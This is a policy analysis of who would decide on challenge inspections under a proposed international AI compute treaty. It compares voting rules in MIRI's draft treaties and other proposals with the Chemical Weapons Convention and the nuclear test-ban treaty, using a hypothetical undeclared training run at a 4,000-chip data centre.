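# Decision rules for investigating suspected violations of an international AI compute treaty

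## What has to be decided, and the rules available

An international AI compute treaty would limit the computing power, or compute, that anyone may use to train advanced AI systems. No such treaty exists, though several groups have proposed one. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, six of which include challenge inspections. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a particular site, which one party requests because it suspects a violation. The paper covers the technical side of enforcement and not the institutions, so its comparison leaves out who would decide whether an inspection takes place. Existing arms control treaties give that decision to different bodies under different voting rules. The choice affects which violations come to light, which states will join, and how easily a government can use the procedure to harass or spy on another.

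### A suspected training run

Suppose such a treaty is in force, and one state's intelligence service comes to believe that engineers in a rival state are training a large AI model without having declared it. The suspected site is a data centre with about 4,000 AI chips. A private company owns the building and the chips, and has declared the site only for running existing models for customers. The intelligence service's evidence is intercepted messages and an informant's reports, which it does not want to show to anyone.

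The rival is the host state because the suspected site is on its territory. It is responsible for meeting the treaty's obligations, even though a company owns the site. It helped write the treaty and has a seat on the executive council, the small body of member states that makes decisions between meetings of all the parties.

Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a chip performs. A treaty can cap the total FLOP for one training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes prohibiting runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. For comparison, it estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

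Outsiders cannot directly observe how many FLOP a data centre performs. Chips are easier to track, because training a leading model takes thousands of them and they are costly, specialised and made by very few firms. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and that only ASML makes the lithography machines these chips require. A treaty organisation could therefore track chips from the factory and work out how much training a given group of them could do. Its records would be incomplete from the start because, by Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, hundreds of thousands to millions of existing AI chips have no known owner.

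Together, the 4,000 chips would pass 10²² FLOP in under two hours and 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week. This rough estimate assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a plausible round number for Nvidia's H100, the chip that Scher and colleagues use as their unit. Sixteen such chips, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored sites, would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

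Everyone knows where the chips are, and the dispute is about what they have been computing. If they had turned up in an unregistered warehouse, their presence alone would breach that sixteen-chip limit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats finding hidden data centres and accounting for the use of known ones as separate tasks. A satellite image may help find a hidden site, but it will not show whether a declared data centre is serving customers or training a new model.

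### Five decisions

When a violation is suspected, the treaty's members face up to five decisions. They can ask the host state for clarification, inspect the site, widen or end the inspection, find that a violation has occurred, and respond to it. The nuclear test-ban treaty of 1996 does not use one voting rule for all five, according to the US government's paragraph-by-paragraph analysis, reproduced on the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV* page. The Arms Control Association notes that the test-ban treaty has not entered into force because states including the United States and China have not ratified it. Its text is still a useful guide to separating the decisions.

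Asking for clarification takes little effort, and there is a good case for letting any state do it without a vote. Under the test-ban treaty, a party could put its question directly to another, which would have 48 hours to answer. But asking can also do damage. Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024) draws on cases from the chemical and biological weapons conventions to argue that a formal request "creates a very public stage", which states could misuse. In the running case, the host state would face a public accusation based on evidence that no other government had seen. The question would also warn the company, which could use the 48 hours to delete its logs. The test-ban treaty encourages clarification but does not require it before a state requests an inspection.

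The decision to inspect is harder because either mistake could do serious harm and there is little time. If the council wrongly refuses, the training run finishes and the company can copy the resulting model elsewhere. If it wrongly agrees, foreign inspectors enter a business whose code, models and customer data are valuable to its competitors and to their governments. Most council members will have to choose between an accusation and a denial without being able to check either. Baker and colleagues list this as a weakness of national intelligence, which is "harder for third parties to verify" than other evidence. The test-ban council would have 96 hours to decide, and inspectors would have to arrive within six days of the request. In six days the 4,000 chips could do most of a 10²⁴ FLOP run.

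Once inspectors are inside, the council no longer depends on the accuser's word, which is a reason to change the decision rule. *Unfinished Business*, a history of the test-ban negotiations from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, describes how the United States argued for inspections in phases, becoming more intrusive only if the earlier phase had left the suspicion unresolved. A compute inspection might begin with counting chips and reading power records, and go on to the company's training code only if those showed discrepancies. The test-ban treaty uses several rules at this stage. An inspection continues after the first progress report unless a majority of all council members votes to end it, whereas drilling for radioactive samples needs a majority in favour. If the inspectors recommend stopping, the inspection continues only if two-thirds of all members vote for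 it.

Finding a violation requires both facts and judgement. Inspectors may establish that the chips ran at full load for three weeks on work that matches no declaration, but somebody must then decide whether this was a prohibited training run or bad record-keeping. Speed matters less at this stage, so a treaty can use a slower procedure and require a higher majority. Under the test-ban treaty, neither the technical secretariat (the organisation's permanent staff under its director-general) nor the inspectors make this judgement. The director-general designates the inspectors for each inspection, and their report gives facts but no verdict on compliance. In an analysis hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the US government interprets the treaty to mean that the council addresses whether a violation has occurred, but each state keeps the right to reach its own verdict.

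A host state may refuse to let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or could define the refusal itself as a procedural violation. Without some such provision, a state with something to hide would do best to refuse entry and argue about the evidence afterwards.

Governments will guard the decision on how to respond more closely than any other. Scher and colleagues would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions and leave room to escalate to disrupting the offender's AI development. Such measures burden the states that apply them and are hard to reverse, so it is difficult to imagine states letting a secretariat or a single accuser decide on them. The accuser may also face penalties. Under the test-ban treaty, the council could make a state that files an abusive request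 pay for the inspection preparations, and could suspend its right to request inspections or to sit on the council.

### Ways to authorise an inspection

Most of the argument in past negotiations has been about the decision to inspect, and there are five basic ways to take it.

A treaty can give each party the right to inspect another without a vote. New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side up to 18 short-notice inspections of the other's bases a year. *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine before ratification, reports these terms from Senate testimony by the chief Pentagon representative at the talks. The quota limited misuse, because a party that used an inspection on a whim had one fewer for a real suspicion.

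Under a rule of secretariat initiative, the director-general sends inspectors based on what the staff know. No state has to make an accusation, but the rule depends on the staff's independence and the information they receive. In the test-ban talks, Israel proposed a partial version in which the secretariat would have held the primary right to request an inspection, but the council would still have had to authorise it by a two-thirds majority. A treaty can split these powers, letting one body request an inspection and another authorise it.

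Under the remaining rules, the council decides. With an approval vote, an inspection happens only if enough members vote for it. With a stopping vote, it goes ahead unless enough members vote against it. Arms controllers call these "green light" and "red light". The Acronym Institute's *The Treaty Provisions*, an account of the test-ban talks, reports that the United States preferred a stopping vote because evidence could disappear during a debate, while China, India, Russia and others wanted an approval vote because they feared harassment and spying. Under a consensus rule, any member can prevent a decision.

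The protection each rule gives a suspect can be measured by its blocking minority, the smallest group that can prevent an inspection. In a council of *n* members where an inspection needs *q* votes for approval, the blocking minority is *n* − *q* + 1, because that leaves only *q* − 1 members who could vote in favor. If an inspection goes ahead unless *s* members vote to stop it, the blocking minority is *s*. Under that rule, *n* − *s* + 1 members can protect an inspection by not voting to stop it, because that leaves their opponents one vote short of *s*.

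For an imaginary council of 15, the formulas give these numbers:

| Rule | Members needed to prevent the inspection | Members needed to make sure of it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval vote, 8 votes needed | 8 | 8 |
| Approval vote, 10 votes needed | 6 | 10 |
| Approval vote, 12 votes needed | 4 | 12 |
| Consensus needed to approve | 1 | 15 |
| Stopping vote, 8 votes needed | 8 | 8 |
| Stopping vote, 10 votes needed | 10 | 6 |
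| Stopping vote, 12 votes needed | 12 | 4 |
| Consensus needed to stop | 15 | 1 |

The size of the council also matters. Scher and colleagues propose one that starts with only the United States and China and may expand later. On a council of two, a majority means both members, so if inspections needed majority approval, each country could veto an inspection of itself. If inspections went ahead unless a majority voted to stop them, each could insist on an inspection of the other.

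With 8 votes needed, the approval vote and the stopping vote have identical rows in the table. The two rules would always give the same result if all 15 members voted for or against, but they can differ when members abstain. Suppose that five members want to inspect the data centre, the host state and two allies oppose it, and seven abstain to avoid offending either side. Under an approval vote, the inspection is blocked because it has only five of the eight votes it needs. Under a stopping vote, it goes ahead because only three members vote to stop it. Abstentions hurt whichever side needs the eight votes, which is the accuser's side under an approval vote and the suspect's side under a stopping vote. In a dispute between two AI powers, many smaller states would probably have reasons to abstain, so how the rule treats abstentions may matter more than the exact threshold.

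The effect depends on counting votes against the whole membership. The full conference of the test-ban parties instead settles procedural matters by a majority of members "present and voting", according to the treaty text in a compilation by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). That phrase normally leaves abstainers out of the count, so the five supporters would beat the three opponents whichever way the treaty framed the question. The drawback is that if twelve members abstained, a vote of two to one could send inspectors into the data centre.

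Recusal, the exclusion of the accused or the accusing state from the vote, also has different effects under approval and stopping rules. Excluding the host state from an approval vote changes nothing unless the treaty also lowers the eight-vote threshold, because the host would not have voted to approve. Excluding it from a stopping vote removes one certain vote against the inspection, and excluding it under a consensus rule removes its veto. Excluding the accuser removes a vote for the inspection under an approval rule but makes no difference under a stopping rule.

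Treaty drafters can also combine the rules. In the test-ban talks, Australia suggested a stopping vote for requests based on the treaty's own sensors and an approval vote for requests based only on national intelligence, both with a two-thirds threshold. Under that proposal, the accuser in the running case would need ten votes for the request on the imaginary council. If the treaty's own meters at the data centre had recorded the discrepancy, the host state would instead need ten votes against it.

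### Three aims

Comparing these rules requires knowing what they are for. Three aims recur in the arguments over them, and each needs to be defined so that evidence could show a rule fails to achieve it.

Enforceability means that a real violation gets inspected. We can test a rule for it by assuming that the company is training a prohibited model and asking whether inspectors would reach the chips while there was still evidence to find. That depends partly on the size of the blocking minority. If the host state and three allies can block an inspection, the rule will fail whenever the host state has three allies. It also depends on how long the process takes, and on whether the host state lets inspectors in once the council has authorised an inspection.

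Legitimacy means that those whom the treaty binds accept who decides and how. Some evidence of it comes from whether states join, whether they admit inspectors after losing a vote, and whether their complaints concern the result or the procedure. UNIDIR recounts that in the test-ban talks, China said it could not sign a treaty in which a simple majority of the council could launch an inspection. The five recognised nuclear powers all wanted permanent seats on the council, which might one day judge them. Acceptance is weak evidence on its own, because suspected states may favour a rule that lets them block their own inspections. A test of legitimacy therefore has to include the states that rely on the treaty for their safety. The company being inspected has no vote. The treaty applies to it through the host state's law, and whether it cooperates inside the building is a separate question.

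Protection against abuse means that a baseless or spying request fails or does little harm. The test case is an innocent company whose accuser wants to see its models or embarrass its government. A high voting threshold for approval may stop the request, but it will also stop some honest ones, because the council often cannot tell them apart in advance. Later, managed access (negotiated limits on what inspectors may see) reduces what a spy could learn from the visit, and penalties discourage a second attempt. Penalties need care, because an inspection that finds nothing does not show that the request was abusive. The intelligence service may have been honestly wrong, and a state that expects punishment for every mistaken suspicion will keep some well-founded ones to itself.

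## Draft AI agreements: who would approve an inspection

Two of the draft agreements that include a voting rule for challenge inspections come from people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. In September 2025 the institute's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Two months later Scher and colleagues on the institute's technical governance team published their agreement. It repeats much of the book treaty's wording but has a different council approve inspections, under a different rule.

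Neither draft is evidence of what governments would sign. In the notes to the book treaty, its authors admit that they are "not policymakers" and do not know international law well, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not exist. But both drafts are detailed enough to apply to the suspected data centre and work out who could keep the inspectors out.

### A majority of fifteen

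The treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would create an agency with a conference of all the parties, a technical secretariat and a 15-member executive council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) would have permanent seats on the council. The parties would elect the other ten members for two-year terms, half of them each year, with the seats spread across regions. Each member would have one vote, and none would have a veto. The permanent members would still have an advantage because they could always vote on inspections of their own sites, while elected states could do so only during their terms.

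A challenge inspection needs a majority, and the council needs two-thirds of its members, or ten, for a quorum. It is not entirely clear whether the majority is of the whole council or of the members present. Article III, on how the council works, requires only "a majority", while Article X, on challenge inspections, requires "a majority of the Executive Council". A majority of the whole council is eight votes however many members attend, while a majority of those present could be as few as six if only ten attend.

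An inspection probably needs eight votes, a majority of the council's fifteen members under Article III. The same article uses the phrase "members present and voting" for changes to technical limits, so the drafters knew how to write a looser rule. An accuser with fewer than eight votes could still argue that the looser rule covers inspections too. The clause containing that rule begins by telling the council to decide "matters of substance" by consensus if it can, and to vote if it has not reached consensus within 24 hours. An inspection is surely a matter of substance, even if the rest of the clause concerns technical changes.

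With five members for the inspection, three against and seven abstaining, the accuser is three votes short of eight. If five of the abstainers were absent instead, a majority of the ten members present would be six, and the accuser would be one vote short. The accuser would win under the looser rule. Negotiators could remove the doubt by writing the number eight into the text.

The quorum creates a different problem, because six members can block an inspection by staying away. The nine who remain cannot vote, even if they all want the inspection. If everyone attended, eight members would have to withhold their votes to defeat the request. An accuser whose opponents are willing to boycott the meeting therefore needs ten cooperative members instead of eight. The quorum adds little protection in return, since the eight-vote requirement already stops a small group from deciding for everyone else.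 It would be simpler to drop the quorum for inspection votes.

The book treaty has no recusal clause, so the host state may vote on its own inspection. This does not matter much on a council of fifteen, because to block the inspection the host still needs seven other members to withhold their votes, or five to stay away with it. Whether the large powers would accept the simple-majority rule at all may matter more. China rejected such a rule in the test-ban talks, though the book treaty does give it the permanent seat it wanted there.

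The book treaty also uses a simple majority for some more serious decisions. Article III applies it to every decision that has no threshold of its own, including a finding that a state has broken the treaty. The same eight members who sent the inspectors could then demand that the state give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which can include military strikes. Appointing the director-general or exempting a medical AI project from the training limits takes two-thirds of the votes. A medical exemption therefore needs more support than a recommendation to use force, which seems hard to justify.

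### A consensus of two

Scher and colleagues would have a council decide whether to approve an inspection. The council would initially have only two members, the United States and China. Article III requires consensus for all "proactive" council decisions, and Article X repeats this requirement for challenge inspections. If one of the two accuses the other of training a prohibited model, the accused can therefore block an inspection by objecting. Nothing in the articles on the council, inspections or disputes removes the accused member's vote.

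Adding a recusal clause would turn the draft into a different treaty. With the host state excluded, the accuser would be the only member left and could approve its own request. Each country would then have a right to inspect the other on demand, much as the United States and Russia had under New START. Two rivals might agree to that.

A host that wanted to cooperate might find consensus easier than an ordinary vote, particularly if it had denied the accusation. In diplomatic practice, consensus usually means that nobody objects, so the host could let inspectors in by staying silent instead of voting for an inspection of itself. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, describes the rule as "unanimous consensus", which sounds stricter and might require every member to say yes. The treaty would need to specify whether silence counts as agreement.

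States outside the council have no such protection, so the United States and China could together send inspectors to a data centre in a third country against its wishes. In practice, a host with an ally on the council would be fairly safe, because either member can refuse. A larger council would protect more states. Scher and colleagues expect that other states with significant power or particular leverage over AI development may join, and each would get the same veto. On a council of five, any member could block an inspection of itself or an ally. A better way to involve more countries, also in the draft, is to invite selected parties into the council's discussions and show them sensitive information without giving them a vote.

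Scher and colleagues defend the small council by arguing that the United States and China lead in AI, that no agreement would work without both, and that a council with few members can change the rules quickly. They also want each government to get the assurance it needs while giving up as little autonomy as possible. Their main argument for consensus, in their notes on amendments, is that it makes the agreement "resilient to short-term pressures to relax thresholds".

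This is a good argument for protecting the training limits, but it does not apply to inspections. A disagreement between the two countries over raising the limit leaves it unchanged, which is the cautious outcome, but a disagreement over an inspection prevents it from happening, which favours the suspect.

The draft does default to caution when the two countries disagree about some declared training runs. A declared run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP cannot start until inspectors representing both China and the United States, who must be physically present at the facility, have approved it in writing. Either country could therefore stop such a run in the other, but could not inspect an undeclared run there without permission.

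The better case for the veto is political. If neither the United States nor China will join a treaty that lets others force an inspection on it, the only alternative to a treaty with this veto may be no treaty. Scher and colleagues republished their proposal in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference in July 2026, and its framework still centres on a coalition led by the two countries. MIRI describes the council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" the United States and China, so the veto may last beyond the treaty's first years.

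### From the request to the site

The two drafts have almost the same procedure for sending inspectors to a site. Any party may request an inspection. The council may also take up a case based on findings by the technical staff's Information Consolidation division, in which case no state has to make the accusation. The request must rest on "credible information about dangerous AI activities", but neither draft defines "credible", so the council members have to judge that for themselves.

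Their judgement depends on what the accuser is willing to show them. Under the treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the accuser could give its intercepts and its informant's reports to the Information Consolidation division, which must protect state secrets. The informant could also report directly to the agency through a confidential channel. Other parties would have to offer the informant and their family asylum.

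Scher and colleagues include the same protections but add a clause that undermines them. Their technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives and may not "filter or withhold information" from either. If the United States handed over intelligence about a Chinese data centre, the technical body would have to pass it to China. The draft also forbids staff to reveal an informant's identity unless strictly necessary, but it has no rule for when the two duties conflict. An intelligence service would probably keep its best evidence to itself, which would make a sincere request for an inspection look weaker. An exception for information about a suspected violation by either country would help.

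Article XI lets a party raise a concern directly with the state it suspects, which then has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to clarify it. Scher and colleagues took the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days, and halved the time because digital developments spread quickly. They think even five days may be too long.

The draft does not make clear whether an accuser must seek clarification before requesting an inspection. Article XI mentions requesting an inspection if the concern remains unresolved, but Article X lets parties request one without that condition. An accuser who feared that the company would delete its logs would rely on Article X, and the host state would reply that Article XI comes first. The draft should state that clarification is optional so that the first case does not begin with an argument about procedure.

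Once the council has called for an inspection, the host state must grant access to the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. Those searches could catch someone carrying out a disk drive, but they would not detect a model that the company sends over its network. Neither draft gives the council a deadline for deciding whether to inspect, whereas the test-ban treaty would give its own council 96 hours. Without a deadline, a council member that did not want to be seen refusing an inspection could keep asking for more information until the training run had finished.

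The host state and the state that requested the inspection must also both approve the inspectors, and the technical staff keep lists of approved people. This is a reasonable precaution against spies if states settle the lists in advance and cannot change them during a dispute. If the host can strike names off after the council has decided, it has a second way to block the inspection, and under the book treaty it could do so even after losing a majority vote. Neither draft has a fallback if the host rejects everyone. The rule also assumes that a state requested the inspection, which is not true when the technical staff raised the case.

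Each draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year on any one party's territory. In the book treaty, this limit protects a state that a hostile majority might otherwise inspect repeatedly, although the same majority can raise the limit. In Scher and colleagues' agreement, the limit does little to protect the United States or China, because each can already veto any inspection. The limit would make more sense if the two countries gave up their vetoes and let each other inspect up to 20 times a year without a vote.

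### What the two governments would rely on instead

The accused country's veto would matter less if the other safeguards in Scher and colleagues' agreement worked well. Every cluster above the sixteen-chip limit would be monitored, and at first inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips. In the running case, the data centre with 4,000 chips should therefore already have monitors. A challenge inspection would be needed mainly if the host had obstructed the monitors or they had missed something.

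Monitoring at declared sites also allows a remedy that needs no vote on an inspection. Under Article VII of the treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the operator must switch the chips off whenever the agency concludes that it cannot be sufficiently sure how they are being used. The operator then has a reason to help the inspectors, because its business stops until they are satisfied. This power could be more useful than a quick council vote, as long as the agency's staff are competent and do not order shutdowns lightly.

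MIRI describes a similar shutdown rule in the November agreement, but that agreement lets each council member veto the technical body's decisions. If an order to shut down a particular data centre counts as such a decision, China could veto an order for a Chinese site, and the United States could veto one for an American site. To prevent this, the treaty would have to make the shutdown automatic or exempt it from the veto.

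Continuous monitoring cannot help at an undeclared site, so Scher and colleagues rely there on what they call independent verification. The United States and China would each use their own intelligence services to check on the other, and the technical body would give both of them its declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. Each side would promise not to interfere with the other's national technical means, such as satellites, or deliberately conceal things from them. Scher and colleagues think, probably rightly, that the two governments would insist on making their own assessments anyway.

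National intelligence is better at raising suspicions than at settling them. Scher and colleagues expect that a determined intelligence service would notice a large secret project with many researchers and chips. They also acknowledge that secret efforts may be hard to detect, particularly inside military facilities, which is one of their reasons for protecting whistleblowers. If American analysts thought a Chinese military site was training a prohibited model and China denied it, satellite pictures could not settle the dispute. An inspection might settle it, but China could veto the inspection.

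Independent verification also does little for the other parties. A country without a large intelligence service would have to believe either the United States or China. Under the book treaty, it could at least be elected to the council that decides on inspections, and the inspectors would come from the agency.

### When the inspection is blocked

Both drafts allow a country to act alone if it believes that another is developing superintelligence. Under Article XII, a party with "credible evidence" may take Protective Actions without the council's permission. These range from cyber sabotage to seizing chips and bombing a data centre. The action must be necessary and proportionate, the party must publish its reasons, and the council reviews the action afterwards. The party should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in emergencies and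 "time-sensitive situations".

A blocked inspection can quite easily lead to Protective Actions. The drafts presume that unauthorised AI development which breaks the training limits is aimed at superintelligence. Credible evidence of a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore strongly support Protective Actions, even if the company only wanted a better chatbot. The accuser could call the matter time-sensitive, because 4,000 chips can finish such a run in about a week. It would not have to request an inspection first, but if it had done so and the host had vetoed the inspection, it could say that it had tried peaceful means.

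Scher and colleagues chose short deadlines in Article XI in the hope that parties would wait for the council's ruling before acting. MIRI likewise presents verification and dispute resolution as alternatives to military conflict, and describes the council as a possible "neutral arbitrator". But when the council has two members and one accuses the other, neither is neutral and either can prevent a ruling. The draft is weakest in a dispute between the United States and China, where military action would be most dangerous.

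The threat of such action might still persuade an innocent host to let inspectors in, since it faces sanctions or worse if doubts persist. But it might refuse for reasons unrelated to AI training, for instance because the site also handles military data. A guilty government would find a veto attractive because an inspection would be certain to expose it, whereas its accuser might do nothing after a veto. Since both innocent and guilty hosts may refuse, a veto does not prove guilt, and under Article X it does not break the treaty.

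The precedents that Scher and colleagues give for Protective Actions are of limited help in judging how an accuser would respond. They cite the 1998 bombing of Iraq, after it failed to comply with weapons inspectors, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025. Iraq shows that a dispute over inspections can end in force, but neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, and both faced much stronger opponents. The United States would have to be far more frightened before it bombed a data centre in China, even if Article XII allowed it.

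Between those two countries, a blocked inspection seems more likely to lead to sanctions, cyberattacks or the end of the agreement. On the last possibility, Scher and colleagues write that leaders may have to weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A government that suspected cheating, had no way of checking and feared falling behind would not need proof to make that choice.

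The council's review after the event would not restrain countries much, because under the consensus rule a country that had attacked its rival's data centre could veto a finding that the attack was unjustified. The treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* avoids this by letting a majority make the finding and requiring the council to report to all the parties.

The book treaty also leaves an accuser in a stronger position if the host refuses to cooperate. Once eight members have approved an inspection, a host that refuses entry is openly breaking its duty to give access within 24 hours, so other governments could support sanctions without having to trust the accuser's intelligence. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the council could also take its recommendations to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council, as the chemical weapons council can. But the United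 States, China, Russia, Britain and France each have a veto in the Security Council, though the book treaty gives them none in its own council.

### Proposals that leave the decision open

An earlier draft treaty left independent investigations to later negotiation. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed banning AI systems that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to develop. States would report where they keep large concentrations of advanced chips, investigate credible threats themselves, and tell the UN Security Council about suspected development of highly dangerous AI. Article V recognises the need for investigations by independent evaluators inside each country, but commits the parties only to negotiate a protocol for them. The parties would also negotiate over a new agency to verify compliance.

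Miotti's draft therefore has no rule for approving an inspection. It leaves disputes to negotiation or other peaceful means that the parties choose. Until the parties had agreed on the protocol, the host state in the running case could refuse to admit anyone. Its accuser could take the matter to the Security Council, but if the host was the United States or China, it could veto any action there. A treaty like this may be easier to sign, since it postpones the hardest question. But the parties might still be negotiating the protocol when the first suspicion arises, and by then at least one of them would know whether it was going to be the accuser or the host.

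The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which the Existential Risk Observatory set out in a 2025 paper, would rely more on technical bodies than on a council of states. It would require strict oversight of AI development above a compute threshold. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models and of developers' information security and management, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

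The institutes would know more about AI than most diplomats, and an audit is less hostile than an inspection demanded by a rival. But an American institute and a Chinese one might well disagree about a Chinese company, and each would answer to its own government. An agreement that leaves the decision to the institutes would still need to specify how many of them must agree and whether the host country's institute may vote.

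A more drastic idea is to put most of the world's advanced AI chips under one international organisation, modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community. That body, which six western European states founded in the early 1950s, had a High Authority with strong executive powers and a Council of Ministers that could constrain it on key decisions. An organisation that controlled the data centres could inspect them without a council's approval. It would need challenge inspections only for chips that a state or company had kept back.

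The coal and steel model does not set a threshold for those inspections, so anyone adapting it would have to decide whether the executive could order one alone and how many states could overrule it. They could also let a minority of members halt suspicious work, so that no group of allies could shield a project. If any five of fifteen members could order a pause, the host state in the running case would need eleven members on its side to prevent one. Five governments could just as easily pause an innocent company's work to hold it back. States would also first have to hand over control of their most valuable computing power, a much larger concession than accepting occasional inspections.

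| Proposal | Who decides | Rule for approving an inspection | Can the accused state block it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Council of 15 | Majority, probably 8 votes, with 10 members present | Not by its vote, but it might reject the inspectors |
| Scher and colleagues | Council of the United States and China, which may grow | Consensus | Yes, if it is on the council |
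| Miotti | Left to later negotiation | None | Yes, until the parties agree on a protocol |
| Existential Risk Observatory | Network of AI safety institutes, which can pause development | Depends on how the institutes reach decisions | Depends on its own institute's role |
| Organisation modelled on the Coal and Steel Community | Strong executive, with member states able to constrain it | Not fixed by the model | Depends on the powers its members keep |

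## The chemical weapons and nuclear test-ban treaties: two opposite voting rules

Either member of the two-member council that Scher and colleagues propose could stop an inspection by objecting. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has banned chemical weapons since 1997, stopping an inspection takes 31 objections on a council of 41. Under the 1996 test-ban treaty, an inspection would need 30 votes in favour from a council of 51. Many of the same diplomats negotiated both treaties, four years apart, at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. The texts are therefore good evidence of what governments will accept when inspectors might come to their own sites.

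### Thirty-one votes to stop a chemical inspection

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives every party the right to request an inspection of any place on another party's territory or under its control (*Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site). The party should first try to resolve the matter through consultation "whenever possible", but does not have to. Nobody has to approve the request. The director-general checks that it contains the required information and starts preparing the inspection.

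The council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which takes a vote of three quarters of all its members. They may stop it only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the scope of the convention. If the council misses the deadline or never meets, the inspection goes ahead.

Three quarters of 41 is 30.75, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes, and any 11 members can protect it by voting no, abstaining or staying away. Neither the accuser nor the host state may take part in the decision. If both have seats, opponents of the inspection need 31 of the remaining 39 votes, so nine members can protect it. A host could argue that "all its members" means all those allowed to vote, which would lower the threshold to 30 votes and raise the number needed to protect the inspection to ten.

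The limited grounds for refusal also help the accuser. A council member who finds the evidence weak has no ground for voting against the inspection. Article IX provides no appeal, so 31 members could still block a sincere request by calling it abusive, but they would have to do so within 12 hours, and many would need instructions from their capitals first.

In the running case, the intelligence service would not have to convince anyone that engineers were training a prohibited model. The request must include "all appropriate information" behind the concern, but "appropriate" leaves some room to hold back intercepts and an informant's name. This is a large advantage over the AI drafts, which apply a test of credibility.

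### From the airport to the building

The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex, requires that the host state get only 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the point of entry. The accuser can withhold the exact location until that notice is due. The council's 12 hours may therefore run out before it knows which site the inspectors will visit.

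After reaching the point of entry, inspectors can wait much longer to get into the building. At a declared facility, the host must bring them to the perimeter within 24 hours of their arrival in the country. For most kinds of declared facility, they then go in after a briefing of at most three hours. At an undeclared site, the host may dispute the accuser's perimeter. It has 24 hours to propose another, which must include the whole of the requested area, and 36 hours to bring the inspectors there. The two sides can then negotiate for up to 72 more hours, and if they don't agree, the host's perimeter stands. The host must give access within the original perimeter no later than 108 hours after the inspectors arrived.

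With the 12 hours' notice, that comes to 39 hours for a declared site and 120 hours for an undeclared one. The 4,000 chips in the running case could do a little over a fifth of a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in 39 hours, and more than two thirds of it in 120. The data centre in that case is a declared site, so a compute treaty that copied these rules would get inspectors there reasonably quickly, but it would be slowest to get them to a secret site. Governments probably wanted the extra days because an undeclared site could be any military base, but a cheating government would have more to gain from the delay than an honest one.

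The convention includes measures to preserve evidence during the wait. The host must start recording the vehicles that leave the site no later than 12 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country. Once the inspectors reach the perimeter, they may photograph the traffic and inspect vehicles leaving the site, but they may not search departing people or private cars. They may also take air and soil samples from a band up to 50 metres wide around the site.

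These measures suit drums of chemicals and heavy equipment. For a data centre, the equivalent of a traffic log would be a record of what passes through its network links, starting when the host receives notice.

### What the inspectors may see

Inside the perimeter, the inspectors negotiate with the host over how far they may go in each place, a process called managed access. The host must allow as much access as it can, but it may take account of its constitutional rules on property and searches, and may protect its national security. It may not use either to hide a violation. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion another way, for instance by partly uncovering an object or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The final report describes how much access the host gave, so a council would learn of obstruction even if the inspectors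 found nothing.

Part X lists protective measures that the host may take:

- remove sensitive papers and cover equipment;
- log off computer systems and turn off displays that show data;
- limit chemical analysis to whether particular chemicals are present;
- have the inspectors choose a set number or share of buildings to enter;
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to some areas.

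A compute treaty could not copy this list unchanged, because computers are incidental in a chemical plant but are the very thing inspectors would examine in a data centre. A company could log off all 4,000 chips, making the inspection pointless, and claim that the treaty gave it the right to do so. The treaty would have to state which machines must keep running and which records the company must keep.

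The limit on chemical analysis is a better model because it lets inspectors learn whether a banned substance is present without learning how the plant makes its legal products. Inspectors at a data centre would need a similar test that showed whether the chips had carried out a prohibited training run without revealing the company's code or its customers' data.

Random selection could also work under a compute treaty. Suppose the 4,000 chips sit in 500 servers, a quarter of which are working on the prohibited run, and the inspectors choose ten servers at random. They would have about a 94 per cent chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰) of choosing at least one server working on the run, while inspecting 2 per cent of the total. This works only if the inspectors can tell what a server has been doing and the company cannot erase the evidence before the inspection.

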